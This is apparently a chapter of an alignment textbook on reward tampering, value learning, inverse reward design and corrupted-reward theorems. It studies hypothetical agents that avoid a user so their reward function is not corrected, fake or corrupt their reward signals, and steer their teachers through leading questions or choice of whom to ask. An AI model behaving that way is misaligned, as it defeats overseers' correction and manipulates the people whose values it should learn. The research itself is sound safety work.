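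Hibbard proved in a 2012 paper that an agent with present scoring won't rewrite its own utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that nothing in the environment can read or change its program, and that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a related 2016 result by Everitt and three co-authors, who found that self-modification is harmless when an agent judges futures by its current utility function but dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent, which judges them by whatever utility function it will have later.

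### Resistance to correction

Present scoring can also make an agent resist correction. Everitt and colleagues show this with a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the user wants diamonds but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that change what the function rewards. A standard reward-maximizer uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both.

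If an agent with present scoring foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. If it instead plans as though its current reward function will guide all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. For moral objectives, which designers are unlikely to get right the first time, the second design seems preferable.

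The same choice arises when the agent improves its world model. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one state and 10% sure of another. Its present model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1), while an updated model lists the states in reverse and stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the numbers in the old order would encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model or to have its reward function changed to match the new one. An agent that plans as though it will always use its present model has no reason to influence the update. This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

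In his 2015 book, Hibbard describes a similar conflict. The model and the utility function are both approximations, so the agent should update them as it gains experience and computing power. However, it may calculate that it can get more of what it currently values by removing the updates from its own design. Mistakes would then remain, and he expects some to be serious. For example, an agent whose model represents a pistol on a table as a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

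Everitt and colleagues add two conditions for belief-based rewards to work. The reward function must read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the signals must reveal progress on the task at least some of the time. Another version of their grid meets the second condition. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, but it starts with a clear view and can restore it later. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps its model predict its signals. If the agent could never get a clear view, its beliefs might contain nothing about real diamonds for the reward function to score.

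*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a form of present scoring in a learning agent. Before learning from each new experience, the agent forecasts how it would behave if it learned from the experience and if it ignored it. It scores both forecasts with its current estimate of long-run reward, and learns from the experience only if doing so wouldn't lower the score. The method reduced reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward, in several grid worlds and in modified versions of three simulated control tasks. These results show that present scoring can work outside a proof, although only in small simulations. Because the check relies on the agent's current estimate, the agent will also reject a good correction if that estimate scores it as harmful.

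### Pointing at a cause

An agent with present scoring can still have the wrong objective, because its model represents both its signals and their causes. For example, the same model can include the states "there is an apricot on the plate" and "the camera shows an apricot". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, described the task as making the agent's objective refer to one particular cause of its signals. Arbital turns its apricot example into a toy problem that researchers could build and test.

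In the toy problem, hidden variables $E_1,\dots,E_n$ describe the environment, and $E_1$ is 1 when an apricot is on the plate. The agent receives a camera image $S$, which depends on the hidden variables in a complicated way, and a simple reward $R$. Its action $A$ affects the next values of the hidden variables. During training, the experimenter limits the agent's actions, for example by clipping every number in its output to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range, only the first $m$ hidden variables ever change. The others stay at 0, and $R=E_1$ as long as they do. An agent whose goal is reward and an agent whose goal is apricots would therefore behave identically.

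The experimenter then allows a wider range of actions, so the agent can change the remaining variables, which might represent fake apricots or control of the reward button. Setting some of these variables to certain values produces a reward without an apricot, and is easier than supplying a real one. The Arbital entry predicts that an agent trained by standard methods will supply apricots at first and then switch to the easier sources of reward. The aim is to build an agent that uses its greater freedom to supply apricots more effectively. When the entry was written, no one had tested the problem.

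The test must also let the agent interfere with the camera image at some stage. If one part of the image always matched $E_1$, an agent that cared only about that part would appear to have learned the right goal, but it might fail later, once it could put a screen in front of the camera.

One of the two approaches Arbital describes is causal identification. The agent learns a causal model of its environment, and the training method singles out $E_1$ while the agent is passive and can't interfere with the signals. The agent must then keep pursuing $E_1$ once it can break the link between the apricot and the image.

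The other approach trains the agent not to tamper. The experimenter widens the agent's range of action several times, each time adding a new and easier way to get reward without an apricot. At first, the agent receives an extra signal $Q$ that indicates when it has faked a reward. Later, the experimenter turns $Q$ off and keeps widening the range to test whether the agent has learned a general rule against faking. The agent must also get better at supplying apricots as its range grows, because otherwise the experimenter could pass the test by switching off the agent's learning.

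Yudkowsky thought the second approach, training against tampering, was worth trying and much closer to something researchers could try with the software of the time. But he preferred causal identification, because training against tampering might teach the agent only to avoid interfering in one way itself. He had more hope that an agent with the right cause as its goal would keep supplying apricots if someone else interfered with the reward button.

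The ward example shows why this argument is persuasive. If a visitor mutes the alarm, a robot that has learned only to leave the alarm alone has broken no rule and may treat the silence as a good sign, whereas a robot whose goal is the patient's comfort has a reason to check on the patient. Training against tampering could still produce the second kind of robot, and Yudkowsky allowed that in the most optimistic case an agent might learn to identify causes in order to pass the test. However, good behaviour during training wouldn't show which kind the designer had built.

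In Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) set out a more general test. The agent should have a causal model, and it should be able to learn concepts at any level of that model, including its sense data, and to learn and pursue a goal. It should also be able to fool its own senses or make fake objects. It passes if it still pursues only the real version of its goal.

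One difficulty with causal identification is that the labels that teach the agent its goal also have many causes. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces the label "strawberry" back through a chain of events in which a farm grows the strawberry, one person puts it on a pedestal, and another sees it and classifies it. The designer wants the agent to form a goal about the strawberry, but the second person's act of classifying it is a closer cause of the label.

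*Stable Pointers to Value II* explains why more examples may not solve this. Its example is a system trained to recognize when someone has built a bridge. If the system classifies camera images, a video of bridge-building can fool it, and designers can't think of every such trick in advance. If it classifies states in its world model, it has a better reason to reject a new trick, because the trick doesn't produce a physical bridge. Designers can also retrain the classifier on the original examples whenever the model changes.

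Even then, the system could learn that "building a bridge" means "the situations that people labelled as building a bridge". This reading fits the training labels at least as well as the intended one, and no further example can rule it out, since people would have to label the same situation as both building a bridge and not building one. The essay suggests asking people to judge made-up examples instead, such as bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. This would only work if the system could explain the states in its model in terms people can understand.

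## The view that every signal is evidence about an unknown objective

A system that picks one reading of its training labels may pick the wrong one, as in the bridge example. A value learner instead keeps a pool of possible objectives, gives each a probability and revises the probabilities as signals arrive.

Dewey proposed this design in *Learning What to Value*. He claimed that a value learner could learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function, as long as its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. They do so with a rule $P(U\mid h)$, which gives the probability of each utility function $U$ in the pool after any history $h$. The agent then chooses the action

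$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid h_t,a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

The outer sum is the same as for Dewey's observation-utility maximizer. The inner sum replaces that agent's single utility function with an average over the pool, weighting each function by its probability given the history. LessWrong's *value learning* compares the result to AIXI, which weighs possible environments in a similar way.

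After the patient chose a half dose of painkiller, the robot assigned a probability of 0.73 to "clear head" and 0.27 to "comfort". A full dose is worth one unit more than a half dose under "comfort" and one unit less under "clear head". Averaged over the two objectives, it scores $0.27-0.73=-0.46$ relative to the half dose, so the robot offers the half dose next time. But the robot still gives "comfort" some weight, so if the pain became so bad that a full dose was worth four units more under "comfort", the full dose would score $4\times0.27-0.73=0.35$ and the robot would offer it instead.

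The essay *Value learners & wireheading* points out that the inner sum depends only on the history, so a value learner still maximizes one utility function over histories. Dewey offers a different way to write that function. The designer states a rule for how histories count as evidence about what people want, instead of scoring every history. The rule can count a press of the reward button as evidence if a person pressed it and ignore the press if the agent did. But a mistake in the rule does as much harm as a mistake in any other utility function.

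### Scoring the future with later evidence

The same essay describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery scores 1, and checking where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone scores every future with its present probabilities, each destination has an expected score of 0.5 whatever the check shows, so checking only lowers the total to 0.4. If it scores each future with the probabilities it will have by then, checking first has an expected score of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A value learner therefore has to use its later probabilities to have any reason to learn.

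This is compatible with present scoring, which protects an agent from corrupting its later objective, because the rule $P(U\mid h)$ stays fixed. When the drone considers a future in which it finds the customer at home, it applies its current rule to that longer history. It would gain nothing by rewriting the rule, since it would judge the resulting future by the original rule.

Real agents can't consider every complete history, and an agent that takes a shortcut may lose this protection. A discussion below the essay gives the example of a hedonist who cares only about the next three years. He takes out a loan due after that and plans to spend it on pleasure. In two years he will care about the following three years and start to worry about the debt, so his best plan today includes a way to stop his future self from worrying. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead has the same reason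 to interfere with its own later planning.

### Steering the evidence

A value learner can also have a reason to influence the people who teach it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates this with a thought experiment called Cake or Death. An agent considers it equally likely either that baking cakes is good or that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death scores 1 under the matching objective. Before acting, it can ask its programmers which objective is right, and their answer will remove its uncertainty.

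| Situation | Score if it asks | Score if it doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown, futures scored with present probabilities | 1 | 1.5 |
| Answer unknown, futures scored with later probabilities | 2 | 1.5 |
| Agent foresees the answer "cake" but stays undecided until it asks | 1 | 1.5 |
| Agent foresees the answer "cake" and already believes it | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the agent repeats the drone's mistake. The second row corrects it, and the agent asks. In the third row, the agent knows its programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided, causes three deaths and scores 1.5, because it still gives killing half the weight, so it avoids the question. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would instead seek the answer "cake" and might sacrifice other things to get it.

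Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every objective $U$ and every action $a$, the agent's average later probability for $U$ must equal its present one:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P_{\text{later}}(U)\mid a\right]=P_{\text{now}}(U)$$

The ward robot's beliefs about pain had this property, since listening to the alarm left the average probability of pain at 0.30. Under the condition, beliefs about values must have it too. An agent that can predict the answer "cake" must believe that answer now, as in the last row of the table, so it has no reason to avoid the question.

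This condition doesn't cover statements that mix values with facts. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is which. It will find out before it acts. Without any moral advice it will make three of whatever is easy and score 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right objective is the hard one, it will make one item and score 1, so it prefers not to hear this. Yet the advice leaves the average probability of each objective at one half, which satisfies the condition. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it must also hold given any fact $f$:

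$$\mathbb{E}\left[P_{\text{later}}(U\mid f)\mid a\right]=P_{\text{now}}(U\mid f)$$

An agent that can predict the advice must now believe, even without asking, that killing is wrong if killing is easy, so avoiding the source no longer helps it.

Agents that meet both requirements seek information about values only to make better decisions. Armstrong said he didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the stronger condition, and that the condition may be too strict to be useful. He thought it might still be wise to build an agent that actively seeks out its values, at least at first. Such an agent might avoid a person whose contrary opinion would make it less certain again, but Armstrong expected that designers who start from his conditions could estimate this effect and weigh it against the benefit. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) has since extended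 the theory of rational choice to agents that refine their own values.

He offered a cruder alternative that he could specify completely. When an agent switches from utility function $u$ to $v$, it receives a constant that offsets the loss or gain it expects from the switch. If it expected 10 points from continuing with $u$ and expects 4 from $v$, it receives 6, so it has no reason to prevent or encourage the switch. But it also stops caring about its future objective. It would sacrifice anything it will value after the switch for a tiny gain beforehand, and it may not maintain the machinery that lets people change its values.

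### Influence without a change in the odds

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a more general theory of agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its objective. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child earns 10 points for doing so under the banker objective, compared with 1 point for becoming a doctor under the doctor objective. Whether the child can manipulate what it learns by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would answer.

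| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Armstrong and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same answer, but the child doesn't know which | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Can change the result, but not its odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The child chooses the objective | Riggable |

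In a riggable process, the agent may choose an action that is worse under every objective it is considering. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point under both objectives. The child expects 9 points from asking her and becoming a banker, and 1 point from asking the father and becoming a doctor, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father would have earned one more point in either career, 10 instead of 9 as a banker and 1 instead of 0 as a doctor.

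An unriggable process prevents the agent from changing the average outcome, but still allows some manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play White or Black depending on a coin toss. Its objective should be for its own side to win, but before the toss it can reverse the rule so that its objective is for its opponent to win. The chance that its objective will be a win for White is one half either way. The program still benefits from reversing the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's condition about facts rules this out, since the reversal changes which objective the program will have if the coin lands heads.

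An uninfluenceable process is safer than either. Here the right objective $R$ depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the agent learns about $R$ by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also give a method based on counterfactuals that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests a similar approach, in which the agent predicts future lessons with a model that leaves out its own influence on them, even though it knows the influence exists. The essay concedes that this looks like doublethink, but says it somewhat resembles how people reason about moral information.

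For moral objectives, designers need this protection most when the evidence comes from conversation. Armstrong lists ways an agent could steer the answers without lying, such as asking people when they are tired, choosing whom to ask, or using leading questions. It could also exploit the trolley problem, in which people often react differently to diverting a train onto one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalize from simple cases could ask about whichever version leads to the moral rule it prefers. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing any design by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a button that rewrote people's brains.

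### A reward function as evidence

An agent can't influence evidence that its designer produced before it started to act, such as its reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted and interpret it in the context in which she wrote it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the reward design problem, which Singh, Lewis and Barto formulated in 2010. A designer has a true reward function $r^*$ in mind but can't write it exactly. She has a model of the world in which she expects the robot to work, a set of reward functions she could write, and an idea of how the robot will behave under each. She has to choose the one that leads the robot to earn the most reward under $r^*$. Singh and colleagues studied designers who compensate for a robot's limitations, whereas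 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the designer's own limitations. *RDA* (2026) extends the reward design problem to designers who describe the behaviour they want in text or video, so that a system has to find a reward function that trains a robot to follow the instruction.

In inverse reward design, the robot is given the proxy reward, the training world and the other proxies the designer could have written, and has to infer the true reward $r^*$. The inference assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the more true reward the resulting behaviour earns in the training world. People interpret speech in a similar way. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

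To turn this into a calculation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each path the robot can take by a list of features $\phi$, such as the number of steps and the squares of grass it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights $w$, and the reward for a path is $w^\top\phi$, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Let $\tilde w$ be the proxy, $w^*$ the true weights, $\tilde M$ the training world and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows the proxy there. The probability that the designer writes this proxy is

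$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

This is the Boltzmann model again, with proxies as the options and $\beta$ as the designer's reliability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as an unknown random variable. It assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the agent's environment. Inverse reward design, by contrast, requires a link between the proxy and the particular environment in which the designer tested it.

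Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate $w$:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w),\qquad \tilde Z(w)=\int\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi_v)\,dv$$

The normalizing term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same quantity over every proxy $v$ the designer could have written, where $\tilde\phi_v$ describes the behaviour that $v$ would have produced.

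A small example shows why this term matters. Alice, the designer in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper, might test her robot in a yard with two routes to a target. The short route crosses three squares of grass. The other follows a dirt path and takes two more steps, each of which subtracts a point. Alice can write a proxy that ignores grass, which sends the robot across it, or one that penalizes grass, which sends it along the path. She penalizes grass. The robot considers two possible values for the true weight of a square of grass, 0 and −2. It treats them as equally likely before seeing her proxy, and sets $\beta=1$.

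| True weight of grass | True reward, short route | True reward, dirt path | Chance that Alice penalizes grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| −2 | −6 | −2 | 0.98 |

The dirt path earns −2 under both hypotheses, so the numerator of the formula is the same for both. The hypotheses differ in the reward for the grass route, which Alice rejected. If she didn't mind grass, she gave up two points by taking the dirt path, which would be an unlikely choice. After normalization, the probability that she dislikes grass rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

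The same term also takes a lot of computation, because for every candidate $w$ the robot has to consider all possible proxies and solve a planning problem for each one to find the resulting behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a limited sample of proxies, and it worked better when the sum also included the candidate itself. The other replaces the proxies with all paths through the training world, which turns the calculation into a standard method for learning rewards from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave under the proxy in the training world, then treats that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations from an expert. The more the robot trusts Alice as a designer, the larger $\beta$ is.

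### Planning when a weight is unknown

Suppose the robot later enters a yard with lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her proxy gives it a weight of 0. The robot starts out believing that the true weight is equally likely to be 0 or −10 per square. The training yard had no lava, so every route there contained zero lava squares. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and the normalizing term. This makes Alice's choice equally probable under both hypotheses, so the robot still assigns each a probability of one half.

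One square of lava now lies on the direct route, and going round it costs 6 points.

| How the robot plans | Cost of crossing | Cost of going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the proxy literally | 0 | 6 | Cross |
| Averages over the two weights | 5 | 6 | Cross |
| Assumes the worst weight | 10 | 6 | Go round |

The robot that averages knows about its doubt, but it behaves exactly like a robot that is sure the weight is −5. Planning for the average reward always amounts to planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot draw a sample of weights $w_i$ from its posterior and choose the path $\xi$ whose worst score in the sample is highest:

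$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\,\min_i\,w_i^\top\phi(\xi)$$

The "worst case" is only the worst in the sample. If the terrible lava weight has a probability of 1%, a robot that draws 50 samples has a 61% chance of missing it. Paths with several unknown terrains make this worse, because a single sample has to contain the bad weight for all of them. If a path crosses ten such terrains and each is bad with probability one half, only about one sample in a thousand makes all ten bad. If the robot instead takes the minimum separately at each step, it needs only one bad sample per terrain. This version was much more robust in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests. It is also more cautious than the evidence requires, since the robot can treat the same feature as bad at one step and good at the next.

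Worst-case planning, unlike averaging, also depends on where the designer puts the zero of each feature. Suppose the ward robot has to set the room to 21 or 22 degrees and doesn't know whether the patient likes warmth, so each extra degree is worth either +1 or −1. If the robot measures from 20 degrees, the options have feature values of 1 and 2 and worst scores of −1 and −2, so it picks 21. If it measures from 23 degrees, the values are −2 and −1, the worst scores are also −2 and −1, and it picks 22, even though the patient and the room are the same.

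Rewards are relative, so the robot needs a reference point against which to compare them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The starting state. The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- The average features of its behaviour in training. The robot tries to reproduce conditions like those its designer approved.
- The other paths now available. The robot prefers a path that compares well with the alternatives under every sampled weight.

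The training features worked best in their preliminary tests. They suspected this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

Doubt about the reward can also affect how a robot learns, before it plans anything. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap between the proxy and the true reward for each state and action, and proposes weaker learning updates where that gap is likely to be large. The robot would then learn less from high rewards that look suspicious, without assuming the worst about everything unfamiliar.

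### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot took the proxy reward literally, while the others used inverse reward design and worst-case planning. The researchers counted how often each robot touched lava.

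In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. The literal robot could walk through lava because the proxy didn't penalize it. The robots that used inverse reward design treated the lava weight as uncertain, since the proxy gave no information about it, and avoided the lava.

Another version gave the robot two sensors that agreed about every square in training. On the test maps, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A robot that took its proxy reward literally could head for the lava if the proxy relied on the first sensor. A robot using inverse reward design also took into account that a reward based on the other sensor would have explained the training behaviour equally well. It therefore went to the real target, which both sensors identified. In Arbital's toy problem, the reward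 and the apricots likewise coincide in training but not afterwards.

When a robot is unsure whether its objective is a signal or a state, this kind of caution protects the state but gives the robot no reason to keep the signal accurate. Suppose the ward robot's training left it unsure whether its designer wanted silence or the absence of pain. By the earlier scores, waiting is worth at least 0.59 under either objective, muting the alarm 0.70, treating the patient 0.68, and doing both 0.87. A worst-case planner does both, even if it measures every score against waiting. The patient gets treatment, which a robot that scores only silence would not provide, but the hospital still loses its alarm.

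In the hardest version of Lavaland, the robot received no terrain features, only 50 numbers for each square, drawn at random around values that depended on the hidden terrain. Alice wanted to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear formula to predict these rewards from 1,000 sample observations of the three familiar terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigned each label its reward.

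With the linear formula, inverse reward design worked nearly as well as in the simple versions. The robot avoided lava even though it had no lava sensor. The 50 numbers for lava differed from those for familiar terrain, so reward functions that penalized them were as plausible as the proxy. With the classifier, all the methods did much worse. The classifier had no category for lava, so it often labelled at least one lava square as a target. It also discarded the raw numbers, which could have revealed something unusual, before the robot started to reason about Alice's intentions. A robot is therefore more likely to notice what its designers left out if it reasons about raw observations, because the designers' own categories may hide the omission.

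These results support the central idea in a very small world. The measure also favours caution, because a robot that never moved would never touch lava.

### What the inference leaves out

Worst-case planning can also make a robot pass up good things. If the unfamiliar terrain were gold, with a weight of 0 or +10, its average value would be 5, but a worst-case planner would count it as 0 and would not take one extra step to reach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot ask its designer about features it is unsure of. A ward robot that avoided every untested treatment would do no new harm, but it would leave some patients in pain it could have relieved.

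The method also fails if the true objective isn't among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only linear rewards, and pointed out that a linear formula probably couldn't come close to the true reward if the robot described terrain by its colour values. Linear rewards remain common, and according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), researchers use them to keep reward inference tractable and explainable. Moral objectives often aren't linear. For example, honesty and kindness may each be good, while the value of a kind remark depends on whether it is honest. A sum of separate scores can't represent this dependence unless the designer adds a feature for the combination.

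Designers may also make the same mistake repeatedly, but the model treats errors as random slips that become rarer as their consequences get worse. A designer who judges every ward by how quiet it is will keep choosing proxies that reward quiet wards, and the robot will take her consistency as evidence that she wants quiet.

Finally, the robot in Lavaland always knows which square it occupies and what its sensors report for every other square, and is unsure only about what Alice wanted. The robot on the ward is also unsure whether the patient is in pain. With linear rewards, it can account for this by replacing each feature with its average over the hidden states, weighted by how likely it thinks each state is. With a 66% chance of pain, it would count 0.66 of a patient in pain and multiply this by each candidate weight. The designer would still need a feature that refers to pain rather than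 to the alarm, a difficulty the state-based view also faced.

### Learning from several reward functions

Later versions of inverse reward design collect more evidence from the designer. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate proxy for each training world, so that she doesn't have to find one that works in all of them. The robot multiplies the evidence from the different proxies:

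$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde w_i\mid w,\tilde M_i)$$

If Alice penalizes grass in a second yard with the same two routes, the probability that she dislikes grass rises from 0.89 to 0.985. This calculation is valid only if her errors in the two yards are independent. If she copied her first proxy without thinking, the second yard provides no further evidence.

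Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people recruited online, 30 for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the reward weights with sliders. On average, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time than writing a joint one, and participants rated it 84.6% easier. The resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the true reward the robot loses by planning with the inferred objective. In the main grid-world and robot-arm studies, the separate proxies still did better when the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the joint proxy.

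Follow-up studies found smaller reductions, averaging 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method helped most when each world contained some but not all of the relevant features, such as three or four terrains out of five. The time saving was significant with five training worlds but not with three, seven or nine. The researchers showed participants the correct path and asked for a reward that produced it. The studies therefore show that people can translate a known goal into weights more easily one case at a time, but they didn't test how well people choose the goal, which is often the harder part of a moral question.

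In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot asks questions. In the paper's example, Alice sets the reward for a flight-booking assistant. She would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best available flight, a \$7 nonstop, and never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. Her final proxy reward shows only which flight was best, so the assistant asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick an \$8 daytime flight and one that would pick a \$6 overnight flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the \$8 flight shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than \$2 to her.

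To pick a question, the program estimates how much the answer would reveal about the true reward $r$:

$$\text{information gain}=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[H(\text{answer}\mid r)\right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the true reward, so a question Alice would answer at random scores zero. Choosing questions this way also reduces the danger of steering, because the program selects them for what they reveal and gives no credit for an answer that makes its task easier. The danger returns if the program instead chooses questions by how much reward it expects afterwards, and its model of Alice's answers allows it to influence which objective it learns.

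Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five small random questions, the inferred rewards worked better in new environments than those from the original method. Carefully chosen questions improved the results further and often identified the true reward exactly. The method could infer rewards that depended on combinations of features even when the questions used only simple linear ones. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its uncertainty became low and it still performed badly, so low uncertainty doesn't prove that the robot has found the right objective.

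The answers in these experiments came from simulated designers who followed the Boltzmann model with exactly the reliability that the program assumed. Real designers may be less predictable, and Mindermann and colleagues list user studies as future work. Like the original method, theirs cannot learn the weight of a feature such as lava if it never appears in the training environment, because the questions are only about behaviour there. They hope to make progress by also choosing the training environments actively, which would require a person or program to include the missing feature in one of them.

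## Whether signals can determine the objective

Asking Alice more questions helps only if different objectives would lead to different answers. Sometimes two objectives fit everything an agent could receive, so the agent couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited data. An objective is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would single it out. When it isn't, the agent needs an assumption from its designers, and that assumption determines what the agent ends up valuing.

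### Two drugs that silence the alarm

Suppose the ward has two drugs. One relieves pain, and the other only stops the patient from moving, so its true reward is 0. The ward's alarm responds to the patient's movements, so it goes quiet after either drug, and the robot receives a reward of 1 each time. The robot therefore cannot tell from its signals which drug relieves pain.

Let $x$ be the share of patients who get drug A. If A is the painkiller, the robot loses $1-x$ points per patient compared with a robot that knew the truth. If B is the painkiller, it loses $x$. Whatever the robot does,

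$$\max(x,\,1-x)\ge\tfrac12$$

The safest policy is to toss a coin for each patient, which loses half a point on average whichever drug works. No learning rule can improve on this guarantee, because the robot receives the same signals in both cases. If it starts out 90% sure that drug A works, it can expect to lose only 0.1 points per patient by always giving A, but that confidence has to come from a source other than the alarm.

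Everitt and colleagues proved a general version in their work on corrupted rewards. It is a "no free lunch" theorem, the usual name for a proof that no method does well on every possible problem. For any world with true rewards $\dot R(s)$ and corruption function $C_s$, they construct a mirror world with true rewards $1-\dot R(s)$ and corruption function $C_s^-(x)=C_s(1-x)$. The observed rewards are identical:

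$$C_s^-\big(1-\dot R(s)\big)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it earns $G$ points of true reward over $t$ steps in the first, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the first world. The best policy in the mirror earns $t-m$, so the agent's losses in the two worlds add up to

$$(M-G)+\big[(t-m)-(t-G)\big]=M-m$$

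At least one of the losses must be $(M-m)/2$ or more. Suppose policies can earn between $m=20$ and $M=80$ points over 100 steps, and the agent earns 70. Its loss is 10 points in the first world, but in the mirror world it earns 30 while the best policy earns 80, so its loss is 50. By the theorem, any policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising, because under that assumption nothing connects the observed reward to the true one.

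The next theorem is harder to dismiss because it assumes much more favorable conditions. Only a few states give false rewards, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true rewards. Even so, in some worlds an agent ends up losing $1-1/n$ points per step (0.9 if $n=10$), where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt.

This can happen to a value learner as well as to an agent that simply maximizes observed reward. After exploring, the value learner settles on the state that looks best on its evidence. The same evidence could come from another world in which only two readings are false, one that makes the worst state look best and one that makes the best state look bad. The theorem concerns the worst case. If false readings occurred at random, the state the learner chose would usually be fine. But an agent that seeks high readings also seeks out the failures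 that produce them, as the shower robot did.

### Reports from other states

The robot learns about each drug only from the alarm of a patient who has just taken it. If an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, and the observed reward is too high, nothing it observes in other states can reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. On the ward, a patient who can move again could tell the robot whether the drug had stopped the pain.

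They illustrate this with two states that are each worth 0 or 1, when at most one state gives the agent false information.

| What the agent learns in each state | Information in state 1 | Information in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward of that state only | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| The rewards of both states | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

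In the second row, the information could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the assumption rules out.

Suppose at most $q$ states give false information. The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a state its designers know to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. For example, if $q = 2$, five states are enough because at least three of them give the right answer, which makes the majority correct.

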